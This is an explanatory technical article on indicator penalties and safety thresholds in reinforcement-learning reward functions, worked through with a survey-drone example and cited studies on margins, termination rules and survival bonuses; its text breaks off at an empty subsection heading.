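# Indicator penalties for safety thresholds in reward functions

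## Rewards, thresholds and indicator penalties

An indicator penalty is a fixed amount that a designer subtracts from a learning system's reward whenever a stated condition holds, for instance whenever a drone flies below a minimum altitude. It is used in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. Indicator penalties are convenient because a designer who wants the system to respect a limit can edit one line of the reward and leave the learning algorithm unchanged. In *Safe Value Functions*, Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) describe this as common practice and observe that engineers treat the choice of penalty as a heuristic. Depending on the design, the penalty can act as a firm limit or only mildly discourage the system from crossing the threshold.

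### States, actions and returns

Reinforcement learning divides time into steps. At each step the learner receives a description of its situation, the *state*, and picks an *action*. It then receives a number, the *reward*, and enters a new state. The *policy* is the rule that picks an action in each state, and training adjusts it to get more reward. The *dynamics* determine how a state and an action lead to the next state. For a flying machine, they are mostly mechanics and weather. When the next state depends only on the current state and action, the setup is called a *Markov decision process*.

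A survey drone photographs farmland. Once a second it reads its height, vertical speed, position and battery charge (the state) and sets its thrust (the action). Pictures from lower down are sharper, so the designer rewards low flight. The *task reward*, the part of the reward for doing the job, is 1 − h/100 per step, where h is the height in metres and the drone stays between 0 and 100. That gives 0.40 at 60 metres and 0.70 at 30. The fields contain trees and power lines, and the operator wants the drone never to go below 30 metres. The task reward doesn't include this limit, so on its own it favours flying as low as possible.

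The learner maximises the *return*, which is the sum of all the rewards to come, with later rewards counting for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The *discount factor* γ is a number below 1, here 0.99, so a reward 69 seconds away counts about half as much as one now. A drone that cruises at 30 metres forever collects 0.70 a step, for a return of 0.70/(1 − 0.99) = 70. No flight can return more than 100. *Bridging Control, Inference, Transport, and Thermodynamics* (2026) interprets discounting by γ as a chance of 1 − γ at every step that the run stops for good, with no reward afterwards. For the drone, this means a 1% chance of stopping each second and an average run of 100 seconds.

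The *value* of a state is the return a policy can expect from that state onward. It equals the expected reward of the present step plus γ times the expected value of the next state. Many algorithms rely on this recursion because it passes the effect of a bad outcome back to earlier states. If a dive leads to a large negative reward four seconds later, the value of the state just before the loss drops first, then the value of the state before that, until the learner also rates starting the dive as a poor choice. Each step back multiplies the effect by 0.99. This hardly matters over four seconds, but with a long delay or a low γ, little of the effect may remain.

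### The indicator and the additive reward

An indicator function turns a yes-or-no condition into a number. The notation 1[h < 30] stands for 1 when the height is under 30 metres and for 0 otherwise. The designer multiplies the indicator by a weight and subtracts it:

R = r_task − w · 1[h < h_min]

Here h_min is the *threshold*, the value at which the indicator switches on, and w is the *penalty weight*, in the same units as the task reward. Massiani and colleagues use the same form, with a set of failure states in place of the altitude test. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (Thomas, Luo and Ma, 2022) uses a close variant that replaces the task reward in every unsafe state with a constant −C, instead of subtracting a penalty from it.

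The table shows an eight-second flight by the drone, with the threshold at 30 metres and w = 5. The drone is too low for three of those seconds.

| Second | Height (m) | Task reward | Indicator | Reward R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 35 | 0.65 | 0 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 31 | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
| 3 | 28 | 0.72 | 1 | −4.28 |
| 4 | 25 | 0.75 | 1 | −4.25 |
| 5 | 28 | 0.72 | 1 | −4.28 |
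| 6 | 32 | 0.68 | 0 | 0.68 |
| 7 | 38 | 0.62 | 0 | 0.62 |

Without discounting, the task rewards add up to 5.43 and the penalties subtract 15, for a total of −9.57. With discounting, the task rewards add up to 5.24 and the penalties subtract 14.41, for a return of −9.17. A cautious flight that matches this one, except that it levels off at exactly 30 metres for seconds 3 to 5, incurs no penalty and returns 5.16, so its return is much higher at w = 5. At w = 0.01, the flight that dips has the higher return, 5.21 against 5.16. The two returns are equal at w = 0.03, which is the average extra task reward per second that the drone gained by flying low.

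The indicator penalty also doesn't depend on how far below the threshold the drone flies. It is w at both 29 metres and 5 metres. A small w can therefore deter small violations but not large ones. At w = 0.1, the net reward per step is 0.61 at 29 metres, which is less than the 0.70 at 30 metres, but it rises to 0.70 at 20 metres and 0.80 at 10 metres.

### What the penalty counts

A step is a *violation* when the system is beyond the limit the designer cares about. In the drone example, the threshold and the limit are both 30 metres, so the indicator equals 1 on exactly the violating steps, and the sum of the indicators is the number of violations.

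In real flight the heights are partly random, because of wind and sensor noise. The expected value of an indicator is simply the probability of its condition: if the drone has a 2% chance of being too low at a given second, that second contributes 0.02. Expectations add, even when one second's height depends heavily on the last, and so

E[Σ 1[h_t < 30]] = Σ P(h_t < 30)

which is the expected number of seconds below the limit. Discounting multiplies each term by γᵗ. On the random-stopping reading of γ, the discounted sum is the expected number of violating steps that the drone reaches before its run ends. In the flight above, three violating seconds count as 2.88. The quantity that the learner maximises therefore splits in two:

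expected return = expected task return − w × expected discounted count of violations

Two drones can have the same average violation time but break the limit in very different fractions of their flights. Suppose one drone spends 60 seconds too low in one flight out of 100, and another dips too low for one second in 60 flights out of 100. Both average 0.6 violating seconds per flight and, without discounting, receive the same average penalty, but the first breaks the limit in 1% of its flights and the second in 60%. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that capping expected cumulative cost is not equivalent to requiring that the system stay inside a safe set for the whole run with some minimum probability, although a suitable choice of cost can make the cap imply the requirement. An indicator cost can do this because the probability of at least one violation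 never exceeds the expected number of violations. If the undiscounted count averages 0.01 per flight, at most one flight in 100 breaks the limit.

The difference disappears when the expected count is zero, because a count cannot be negative and so violations must have probability zero. Massiani and colleagues call the discounted sum of indicators the *risk*, and prove for deterministic systems that a controller is safe from a given starting state exactly when its risk there is zero.

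### Hard constraints beside penalties

A hard constraint is a condition that a policy must meet to be a candidate in the first place. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describe a prevalent approach to safety in the field as maximising expected cumulative reward subject to constraints. For the drone, the *constrained problem* is:

maximise E[Σ γᵗ r_task(h_t)] over the policies that keep h_t ≥ 30 at every step

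The *penalised problem* is:

maximise E[Σ γᵗ (r_task(h_t) − w · 1[h_t < 30])] over all policies

In the constrained problem, a policy that spends even one second at 29 metres is ruled out, however much task reward it earns. The penalised problem allows every policy and counts a violation as one more term in the total reward. The constrained problem also needs a starting point that satisfies the limit. If a drone begins its run at 20 metres, it has already broken the limit, so no policy qualifies.

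*A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) distinguishes constraints on expected cumulative cost, which tolerate an occasional violation, from instantaneous constraints, which must hold at every time step. The 30-metre rule is an instantaneous constraint.

Replacing a constraint with a penalty is an older idea than reinforcement learning. In *Variational Methods for the Solution of Problems of Equilibrium and Vibrations*, an address of May 1941, Courant considered an elastic membrane whose edge can move, but only by adding energy proportional to the square of its displacement, as if held by springs. As the springs stiffen, the edge behaves more like a clamped one, and Courant concluded that rigid constraints are idealised limiting cases of very large restoring forces. The textbook chapter *Penalty and Augmented Lagrangian Methods* credits Courant with the first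 quadratic penalty and gives the general recipe, which is to keep the original objective and add a term for each constraint that is positive where the constraint fails and zero elsewhere. For minimisation problems, it also describes the extreme case of a function that equals the objective where the constraints hold and is infinite everywhere else. Minimising this function is equivalent to solving the constrained problem, but the jump at the boundary makes doing so directly impractical. An indicator penalty keeps the jump but gives it a finite height w. Whether a finite height can be enough depends partly on the penalty's shape, and *CSPO* (2026) notes that smooth penalties typically need an infinite coefficient.

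### When the two problems agree

Surveys tend to rank penalties among the weaker ways to ensure safety. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (2021) distinguishes three levels of safety: guaranteed satisfaction of a constraint, satisfaction with a stated probability, and satisfaction that the method only encourages, for example through a penalty term in the objective. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) likewise puts reward shaping at the soft end of a continuum. It recommends soft methods for exploration in simulation, limits that express preferences, and violations the system can recover from, and hard methods only where a single violation is catastrophic.

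Massiani and colleagues reach a more favourable conclusion for deterministic systems in which failure, once unavoidable, occurs within a bounded time. They prove that if the penalty exceeds some finite value, every optimal policy of the penalised problem is safe and also solves the constrained problem.

The low ranking and the theorem conflict less than they seem to. The low ranking makes sense for a designer who does not know whether the penalty is large enough, while the theorem assumes that it is. The theorem also concerns optimal policies, and training passes through many policies that are far from optimal. Thomas and colleagues point out that model-free algorithms, which learn without a predictive model of the dynamics, must typically commit some violations before they learn to avoid them. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* stresses that instantaneous constraints,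 by contrast, aim to prevent every collision, even during learning. A drone that learns from a penalty will probably cross the 30-metre line many times during training, even if its final policy never does.

A learner of this kind receives only the total reward R, which doesn't always show whether the drone breached the threshold. Suppose w = 0.5. A drone at 60 metres gets a task reward of 0.40 and no penalty, so R is 0.40. A drone at 10 metres gets a task reward of 0.90 and a penalty of 0.50, so R is again 0.40. Returns then add the rewards from each step, so enough task reward elsewhere in the flight can make up for a violation.

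The weight determines whether that trade increases the return. At w = 0.1, cruising at 10 metres forever returns (0.90 − 0.10)/0.01 = 80, compared with 70 for cruising at 30 metres. At this weight, an optimal policy for the penalised problem will spend most of its time below the limit, and a learner that finds such a policy has correctly solved the problem the designer specified.

The dynamics matter because the penalty arrives later than the decision that caused it. If the drone is at 36 metres, sinking at 6 metres per second, and its brakes can slow it by at most 2 metres per second each second, it needs 9 metres to stop. It will therefore descend to 27 metres or lower whatever it does next. Thomas and colleagues illustrate the same problem with a car that has not yet hit a pedestrian but is already too close and too fast to stop. The bad decision came while the indicator was still zero.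 By the time the penalty applies, the drone has collected several seconds of good task reward, and discounting by γ has reduced the penalty's weight. A machine that responds slowly can therefore need a larger w than a more agile one with the same reward.

Changing w cannot correct a badly chosen threshold. If the designer sets h_min to 25 metres, the indicator is zero at 27 metres, so even a very large penalty will not keep the drone at 30 metres. The penalised problem may then exactly match a constrained problem with a limit of 25 metres rather than 30.

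## Placing the threshold

The operator's limit and the indicator's threshold are separate numbers, even though both have mostly been 30 metres so far. The limit comes from the job, but the designer can set the threshold anywhere. A threshold below the limit fails, as the 25-metre example showed. A threshold above the limit is often sensible because drones take time to react and stop, and altimeters are inexact. *Intercepting Unauthorized Aerial Robots in Controlled Airspace Using Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes an extreme case, in which a simulated pursuit drone loses 2,000 points for flying below 2,000 feet (about 610 metres). The designers only wanted to avoid contact with the ground, which caused errors in their flight simulator.

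### Unrecoverable states and the safe set

In the example from Thomas and colleagues, the car that can no longer stop for the pedestrian is in an *unrecoverable state*, which is not yet a violation but leads to one whatever the car does next. A second car, further back, still has room to stop, so it is in the *safe set*, the states from which violation can be avoided for ever. This car can avoid the collision, but it will leave the safe set if it keeps accelerating.

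Massiani and colleagues call the safe set by its control-theory name, the viability kernel. A system can stay inside it indefinitely, but once it leaves, it fails within a finite time. The *time to failure* is the longest time that can pass between entering an unrecoverable state and the violation. For the car, it is at most the time needed to brake to a standstill, because by then the car has either hit the pedestrian or stopped. Thomas and colleagues assume that a single bound on this time holds for every unrecoverable state, which excludes systems that can delay an inevitable failure for arbitrarily long. The penalty needed grows steeply with this bound.

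For a drone, the definition of a violation must exclude landing. The drone has to land when its battery runs low, so no state would be safe if the 30-metre rule applied to landings.

Thomas and colleagues ask the engineer to specify only the violations, because listing the unrecoverable states would require knowledge of the dynamics. The learner can in principle identify those states itself, since a penalty at the end of a dive lowers the values of the states before it. With a large enough penalty, ideal training and an accurate simulator, a threshold at exactly 30 metres would therefore be enough. Designers move the threshold because they doubt that one of these conditions holds.

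### The drone's stopping distance

Suppose the drone can accelerate upwards at a = 5 m/s², faster than the one in the earlier braking example. Braking from a descent speed v takes v/a seconds and v²/(2a) metres of height. At 10 m/s, that is 2 seconds and 10 metres. If the motors respond half a second after the altimeter reading, the drone sinks another 5 metres before it starts to brake. The altimeter may also read up to 3 metres too high. To be sure of stopping at 30 metres or above, the drone must command braking by the time its altimeter reads 48 metres.

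| Descent speed | Limit | Stopping distance | Delay | Altimeter error | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 30 m | 10 m | 5 m | 3 m | 48 m |
| 20 m/s | 30 m | 40 m | 10 m | 3 m | 83 m |

Doubling the speed quadruples the stopping distance, so a threshold that works at 10 m/s is much too low at 20 m/s. A drone that descends past 48 metres at 20 m/s has fallen to 38 metres by the time its motors respond, and it needs 40 metres to stop, so it hits the ground at more than 4 m/s. Yet the same threshold penalises a drone that hovers at 40 metres, which is in no danger.

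Altitude alone is therefore the wrong variable. Whether the drone can still respect the limit depends on its height and its descent speed together, and a better indicator uses both:

1[h − v²/(2a) < h_min]

Here v is the descent speed, which counts as zero when the drone is level or climbing, and h_min is again 30 metres. The expression h − v²/(2a) is the lowest height the drone will reach if it brakes fully from now on. At 60 metres and 20 m/s it equals 20, so the indicator is 1 although the drone is still 30 metres above the limit. The indicator is 0 for a drone hovering at 31 metres. The designer subtracts another 0.5v + 3 from the height to allow for the delay and the altimeter.

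Without delay or sensor error, this indicator equals 1 in exactly the violating and unrecoverable states. A policy that enters an unrecoverable state will break the 30-metre limit anyway, so the penalty rules out nothing that the constrained problem allows and does not reduce the achievable task reward. Massiani and colleagues argue more generally that a designer can change the reward outside the safe set without changing which safe behaviour is optimal, but they add that designers rarely know the safe set accurately.

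The speed-dependent indicator also applies the penalty earlier. If the drone never descends faster than 20 m/s, its time to failure is 4 seconds. An indicator based only on altitude may stay at zero for all 4 seconds, while the speed-dependent one switches on at the start. This follows Massiani and colleagues' advice to penalise the earlier state when one doomed state leads to another.

### What each kind of margin costs

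A designer can add a fixed margin to the limit, make the condition depend on speed, or predict the lowest altitude the drone will reach. The table compares these options by the lowest altitude at which level flight avoids the penalty, and by the return from cruising at that altitude forever.

| Rule | What the designer must know | Lowest level flight | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| No margin | The limit | 30 m | 70 |
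| Fixed margin, descents up to 10 m/s | Top descent speed, braking power, delay, altimeter error | 48 m | 52 |
| Fixed margin, descents up to 20 m/s | The same | 83 m | 17 |
| Speed-dependent condition | The same, but current descent speed instead of top speed | 33 m | 67 |
| Predicted minimum altitude | A model of the drone and its surroundings | 33 m plus an allowance for model error | 67 or a little less |

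#### Fixed margins

The fixed margin is the simplest to build, but it restricts flight the most because it leaves room for the drone's fastest possible dive even when the drone isn't descending. A separate cap on descent speed allows a much lower threshold. If the drone can't descend faster than 10 m/s, a threshold of 48 metres is enough, rather than 83.

A fixed margin can also be a proportion of the limit. Catak, Altunkaya and colleagues (2024), in *Enhanced Flight Envelope Protection*, trained a controller that corrects a pilot's pitch commands in a simulated F-16 fighter. The controller must keep load factor (the g-force), pitch rate and angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air) within limits. The penalty for angle of attack starts at 0.9 times the maximum, to keep the controller from getting close to the limit. The penalties for load factor and pitch rate start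 at their limits.

The factor of 0.9 makes this margin look stricter than it is. The penalty is the square of the relative excess over the 0.9 line, so it starts from zero instead of jumping. At the true limit, the relative excess is one ninth, so the penalty is about 0.012 before it is multiplied by the designer's weight. The controller receives 0.1 per step just for keeping the flight going, so unless the weight is large, it can fly well into the margin with little loss of reward.

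In a test with the strongest pitch command used in training, the learned controller exploited the angle-of-attack limit more aggressively than a classical protection system, and both stayed within bounds. In a sweep of constant pitch commands, the lowest command briefly took the aircraft past a negative limit. Catak and colleagues accepted this because they count a failure only after two seconds beyond the limit. They did not train a version without the 0.9 factor, so we can't tell from their results how much of the protection came from the margin.

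Chemical engineers call such a margin a *backoff* and have better measurements of its benefits. In *Constrained Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Process Optimization*, Pan, Petsagkourakis and colleagues (2020) trained controllers for two simulated batch processes. They then adjusted the backoffs until the share of simulated runs that broke a constraint met a target. The backoffs tighten a constraint on the choice of action rather than forming part of a penalty, but the trade-off is the same.

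In the first process, in which cyanobacteria produce a pigment, the backoffs cut the share of runs with a violation from 82% to 1%. The final pigment concentration fell from 0.169 to 0.166, a loss of under 2%. In the second process, a reactor that had to stay below 420 kelvin, the share fell from 44% to 9%, against a target of 10%, and output fell from 680 to 532, a loss of 22%. The loss from a margin evidently depends on how much of the reward lies close to the limit. The survey drone is a bad case because every extra metre of height reduces its task reward.

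The right width for the margin depends on what could go wrong. *Dynamic Constraint Reconstruction Based Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Control* (2026) takes the permitted range of each joint in a robot arm and moves both ends inwards by a constant for that joint. This margin covers the error that remains after the controller has estimated outside disturbances.

Other designs let the margin vary. Mowbray, Petsagkourakis and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Chance Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Batch Process Control*, were concerned that a learner exploits the quirks of the model it trains on, so a policy that is safe in simulation can break constraints in the real plant. They used a Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates the uncertainty of each prediction, and widened the margin where uncertainty was larger. A separate search then tuned the overall width to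 balance risk against performance. *Proactive Context-Forecasted Safety Constraints for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies a similar idea to collision avoidance in changing conditions, widening the clearance buffer as the forecast becomes more uncertain. Collision rates stayed close to zero, but reward fell somewhat when conditions changed more strongly.

#### Speed-dependent conditions

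A speed-dependent condition needs a reliable measurement of descent speed and a cautious value for a. If a weak battery or a heavy camera reduces the drone's upward acceleration from 5 to 4 m/s², its stopping distance from 20 m/s grows from 40 to 50 metres, and a formula that still uses 5 underestimates it by 10 metres. Using a = 4 throughout makes the drone descend more slowly but does not affect level flight, where v is zero.

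Rewards for real quadrotors contain related terms. *E2E-Fly* (2026) recommends a term for hovering and landing that ties the permitted descent speed to height above the ground. For collision avoidance, it describes a penalty that applies only while the drone approaches an obstacle and increases with the speed of approach.

#### Predicted minimum altitude

The formula h − v²/(2a) is itself a simple prediction, and it works because the drone brakes at a constant rate above flat ground. A drone in level flight at 40 metres has a descent speed of zero, so the formula gives no warning if the ground ahead rises by 25 metres, but a prediction that includes a terrain map does.

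The theory behind this is *Hamilton-Jacobi reachability*. As Massiani and colleagues explain, it assigns each state a value equal to the closest distance to failure the system will reach under the best possible control. For the drone, this is the highest minimum altitude it can achieve, measured from the limit. States with negative values are violating or unrecoverable, so an indicator that switches on below zero has the threshold in the right place by construction. But computing these values usually takes a good model and a lot of effort.

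Aviation uses a version that needs less computation. Automatic ground collision avoidance systems take control from a pilot who is about to fly into terrain. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) lists the requirements for one such system, which must act when its projected recovery path meets the terrain profile plus buffers. The recovery is always a roll to wings level followed by a pull-up, so the computer doesn't have to search for the best escape. Designers also want to avoid acting too early, because pilots find unnecessary recoveries a nuisance. *Nuisance-free Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design* (2025) therefore describes a design whose goal is a last-second recovery that approaches the buffer without entering it. Even with a prediction, a fixed buffer is still needed to absorb the prediction's errors.

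A learner can also learn the prediction from data. Pan and colleagues trained a neural network to estimate the worst constraint violation later in the run from the current state and action. They compare this to a driver speeding towards a wall who has to know when to brake. Their estimate describes what happens under the policies that generated the training runs, whereas reachability assumes the best possible control. The estimate can therefore give a false alarm in a state from which a better policy would avoid a violation.

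The forecast must also extend far enough ahead to cover the time to failure. Suppose a drone descending at 20 m/s brakes fully at 65 metres. After 2 seconds it is at 35 metres, so a two-second forecast gives no warning, but after 4 seconds the drone reaches its lowest point, 25 metres. Longer forecasts are less accurate, however, because each step builds on the errors of the one before. Thomas and colleagues, whose method predicts ahead with a learned model, tried 5 and 10 steps on simulated walking and running robots and found 10 slightly better.

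### Why the drone flies at the threshold

A well-trained drone will probably fly close to the threshold, wherever the designer puts it. The task reward increases with every metre of descent, and the indicator adds no reward for extra clearance. If w is large enough to deter flight below the threshold, the best height in still air is exactly the threshold. Designers should therefore choose the threshold as the height at which the drone will work.

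*Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Zhu et al., 2026) proves a related result for limits on expected cost, such as an allowance of one violating second per flight. If every policy with the highest possible reward exceeds the allowance, then every policy that is optimal within the allowance uses all of it. Suppose a policy leaves some of the allowance unused. Mixing in a small enough share of a policy that has higher reward but breaks the limit would raise the reward and keep the cost within the allowance, so the first policy was not optimal. The paper also observes that standard training methods often settle short of the boundary, so a real drone may fly somewhat higher than the theory implies. This extra clearance is a by-product of training, and a longer training run could remove it.

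*Viability of Future Actions* (Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues, 2025) shows the same tendency in a small grid world with a cliff. The agent loses one point per step, so the best path is the shortest one, which runs along the edge, where one wrong step means a fall. The paper's remedy is *entropy regularisation*, a bonus for keeping the choice of actions random. Fewer actions are safe near the cliff, so the policy has less room to act randomly there and earns a smaller bonus. It therefore moves away from the edge.

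They also rewarded a simulated pendulum for leaning towards 40 degrees, and penalised it by 90 for tipping past 90 degrees. Its motor was too weak to recover from a lean of 40 degrees, so the target lay outside the safe set even though it was 50 degrees short of the limit. The trained policies leaned towards the target but stopped while the motor could still recover. With a larger bonus they stayed closer to upright and withstood stronger random disturbances, but earned less reward. A large enough bonus outweighs any fixed penalty, so increasing it too far can make the policy less safe. A designer who wants a particular clearance in metres can set it more directly by moving the threshold.

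### Gusts and altimeter errors

Flying exactly at the limit is harmless only if nothing disturbs the drone. Suppose gusts make its height vary around its target in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 metres. A drone trained in still air with the threshold at 30 metres will aim for 30 and spend half its time below the limit.

The designer can fix this in two ways. The first is to keep the still-air simulator and raise the threshold to 36 metres, three standard deviations above the limit. The drone then aims for 36 metres, and gusts take it below 30 in about 0.1% of seconds. The second is to leave the threshold at 30 and add the gusts to the simulator. The reward function then penalizes each dip below 30, and the learner chooses its own clearance. With w = 5, the best height to aim for is again about 36 metres, because flying higher would lose more task reward than it would save in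 penalties.

Training with gusts and also setting the threshold at 36 wastes reward, because the drone keeps its 6 metres of clearance above the threshold and flies at about 42. The threshold should cover only the hazards that the simulator leaves out or understates. For example, if real gusts are twice as strong as the simulated ones, a drone that aims for 36 metres is below the limit in 6% to 7% of seconds.

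Constant sensor errors are worse than random ones. If the altimeter reads 3 metres too high, a drone that holds a reading of 30 metres is really at 27, and it is in violation every second. If the reward also uses the altimeter reading, the indicator stays at zero throughout. In a simulator, the designer can avoid this by computing the indicator from the true height while giving the policy a reading whose error changes from flight to flight. The reading doesn't show which way the altimeter is wrong, and the indicator penalises every flight that leaves too little margin for the error. On a real drone, the true height is usually not available, so the designer has to add the 3 metres to the threshold.

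## Choosing when the penalty is charged and whether the episode ends

So far, the drone has lost w for every second it spends below the threshold. A designer can also charge w only once, when the drone crosses the threshold, or charge it once and end the *episode*, a single training run from start to reset. The best way to fly is quite different under each rule, even though the code differs by only a line or two. The comparison below uses the original task reward of 1 − h/100 per second, with γ = 0.99 and w = 5, so cruising at 30 metres forever has a discounted return of 70.

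### Three rules for the same dip

Suppose a gust pushes the drone from 30 metres down to 25.

Under the per-step rule, each further second at 25 metres earns 0.05 more task reward than a second at 30 and costs 5. The optimal policy therefore climbs back as fast as the motors allow. The rule puts a price on duration, and a dip of n seconds costs

w(1 + γ + … + γⁿ⁻¹) = w(1 − γⁿ)/(1 − γ)

At w = 5, the total discounted penalty is 14.85 for a drone that spends three seconds below the altitude threshold and 500 for one that never climbs back above it. No deliberate dip increases the return, because even flying just above the ground earns only 0.30 extra task reward per second.

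An entry charge applies when one height is at least 30 metres and the next is below 30. After the gust, the drone has lost the 5 whatever it does next, so only the task reward still matters. The optimal policy stays below the line and descends as far as it can. Climbing back would reduce the task reward and, in gusty weather, expose the drone to a second charge. Raising w strengthens the incentive to stay below, because it increases the penalty for another crossing.

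The entry charge also favours long violations over short ones. A drone that deliberately drops to just above the ground recovers the penalty of 5 in about 18 seconds, and over an unlimited flight its gain before the penalty is 30. A w above 30 deters deliberate entries, but after an accidental one the drone still has no reason to climb.

Refunding the penalty when the drone climbs back above the line fixes the rule. If the designer subtracts W on entry and adds W back n seconds later, the dip reduces the discounted return by W(1 − γⁿ). A per-step penalty of W(1 − γ) gives exactly the same reduction, so an entry penalty of 500 with a full refund is equivalent to the per-step rule with w = 5.

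Under the third rule, the drone collects a last reward of 0.75 − 5 and the episode ends. It also loses about 69 of future task reward, which would deter it from crossing the line even at w = 0.

| Rule | Cost of a three-second dip | Cost of staying below forever | Best course after the gust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every step below | 14.85 | 500 | Climb back at once |
| Once, on entry | 5 | 5 | Stay below and descend further |
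| Once, ending the episode | 5, plus about 69 of future task reward | The same | None, as the episode is over |

If crossing the limit ends the episode, the drone never practises flying below 30 metres. When a gust pushes a real drone down to 29 metres, it keeps flying, but its policy has had no training in how to recover. The per-step rule is usually better for a limit that the system can cross and return from. Ending the episode suits events such as hitting the ground, after which there is nothing left to control.

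The two rules can also impose the same total penalty. In the theory of Thomas and colleagues, an unsafe state repeats forever, so the reward of −C at each step adds up to −C/(1 − γ) after discounting. In their experiments, a violation ends the episode, and the algorithm assigns that same total to the unsafe state as its value. With C = 5, the drone would receive a penalty of 500 for a single violation.

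### When an early crash is the best policy

Losing all future reward deters an agent only if that reward is positive. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) proved in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* that, for an idealised agent that knows its environment exactly, ceasing to exist is equivalent to entering a state that gives zero reward forever. Such an agent avoids an action that would certainly end it if all rewards are non-negative, but takes one whenever it is available if all rewards are negative.

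Suppose the drone's designer now wants the survey done quickly, and replaces the reward for sharp pictures with a penalty of 0.1 per second. The discounted penalties total 0.1/(1 − 0.99) = 10 if the drone flies forever, and 10(1 − 0.99ⁿ) if it finishes the survey in n seconds. The total for a finished survey passes 5 at about 69 seconds. A crash ends the episode with a single penalty of 5, so if the survey takes two minutes, the drone gets its highest return by crashing immediately.

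A bonus for finishing can change this. Let c be the cost per step, n the number of steps left in the survey and B the bonus at the end. An immediate crash is the better choice when

w < c(1 − γⁿ)/(1 − γ) − γⁿB

The same comparison applies when the reward varies from step to step. Crashing gives a higher return whenever the best return from flying on is below −w.

For a 200-second survey, the time penalty totals 8.66. With a crash penalty of 5, the finishing bonus has to be at least 27.3, because discounting reduces its value at the start of the flight to 13%. It is simpler here to raise the crash penalty above c/(1 − γ), which is 10. This removes the incentive to crash for surveys of every length, with or without a bonus.

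A change that looks harmless can also cause the problem. Suppose the designer rewrites the original task reward as −h/100, subtracting 1 from every step. If flights never end, every return falls by 100 and the ranking of policies doesn't change. If crossing the threshold ends the episode, longer flights lose more than shorter ones. Cruising at 30 metres forever is now worth −30, while crossing the threshold at once is worth about −5. Martin and colleagues note that this is unusual, because adding a constant to the reward normally doesn't change an agent's behaviour.

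Irpan (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet*, describes a case he heard from a colleague who was training an agent to navigate a room. Walking out of bounds ended the episode without a penalty. Negative rewards were common in the room and positive ones were hard to get, so the agent learned to leave immediately for a reward of zero.

Safety penalties can also make a crash the better option by themselves. Suppose the drone receives a penalty of 5 for every second below 30 metres, and hitting the ground ends the episode with no further penalty. A downdraught is about to hold the drone at 25 metres for 20 seconds. Waiting it out and then cruising at 30 metres returns about −20, while a three-second dive into the ground returns about −12. To correct this, the reward function needs a separate, larger penalty for crashing.

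One remedy is to make the penalty depend on the time left in the episode. PDE Control Gym's *Pre-implemented Rewards*, part of the documentation for a set of simulated control tasks, describes a reward that multiplies the penalty for ending early by the time remaining. For the drone that is penalized 0.1 per second, a crash penalty of 0.2 per remaining second would always exceed the penalties it avoids by crashing. The learner then needs the remaining time as part of its state.

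A terminal penalty can also be too small compared with the reward the system collects before the crash. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) compares a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. Of nine published reward functions for self-driving cars, seven gave the car that crashed a higher return. The paper adds up the rewards without discounting, so these orderings come from the rewards themselves.

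Readers of such papers often can't do this calculation, because it requires knowing the reward, the termination rule, the discount factor and the length of a step. Of the ten papers that Knox and colleagues examined most closely, only one described all four thoroughly.

### Survival bonuses and hovering

A common way to prevent early crashes is a *survival bonus*, a constant reward for every step on which the system has not failed. If the designer adds a bonus of 0.3 per second to offset the time penalty of 0.1, the drone receives a net 0.2 per second and no longer gains by crashing. But hovering forever then has a discounted return of 0.2/0.01 = 20, so if completing the survey ends the episode with a reward of 15, the optimal policy never completes it.

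In general, with a net reward of r per step, finishing is better than hovering only if

B > r/(1 − γ)

With a finishing bonus of 15, r has to stay below 0.15. A survival bonus between 0.1 and 0.25 therefore avoids both the early crash and the endless hover. The original task reward also acts as a survival bonus, because it gives 0.70 per second at 30 metres. If completing the survey ends the episode, the completion reward has to exceed 70, or the drone will keep circling over fields it has already photographed.

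A designer can introduce a survival bonus by accident. A penalty of 5 for every second below 30 metres and a bonus of 5 for every second at or above it create the same difference in reward between safe and unsafe seconds, but the bonus version adds 5 to every second of flight, worth up to 500 over an endless flight. Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2022), in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, warn that bonuses can make an agent delay the end of an episode and penalties can make it seek the end. To require something instead of forbidding it, they recommend keeping the sign and inverting the condition, so that the designer penalises 1 − I, where I is the original indicator.

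#### Walking robots

Most of the evidence on the size of the bonus comes from simulated walking robots. In *Learning to Locomote*, Reda, Tao and van de Panne (2020) trained a two-legged walker with survival bonuses of 0, 1 and 5 per step, and tested all the policies without the bonus. A bonus of 1 worked far better than the other two. The walker tended to fall forward with no bonus, because a basic gait was too hard to discover, and it balanced without ever taking a step when the bonus was 5.

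*Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning* (2018) used a different training method and got a different result. It found that the standard bonuses led to policies that stood still for a thousand steps, and removed them during training. So the best bonus depends on the learning algorithm as well as on the inequality above. In both studies, standing still was probably a local optimum, a policy that small changes don't improve although a much better one exists.

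Survival terms are still used. The reward in *HuMBLE* (2026), a system for training humanoid robots to move, includes a positive constant on every step to discourage early termination and keep the total reward positive. Designers should remove such terms before measuring the effect of a safety penalty. Thomas and colleagues removed them from their test tasks because a bonus for not falling over already encodes part of the safety objective.

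#### Zero as the default value of an ending

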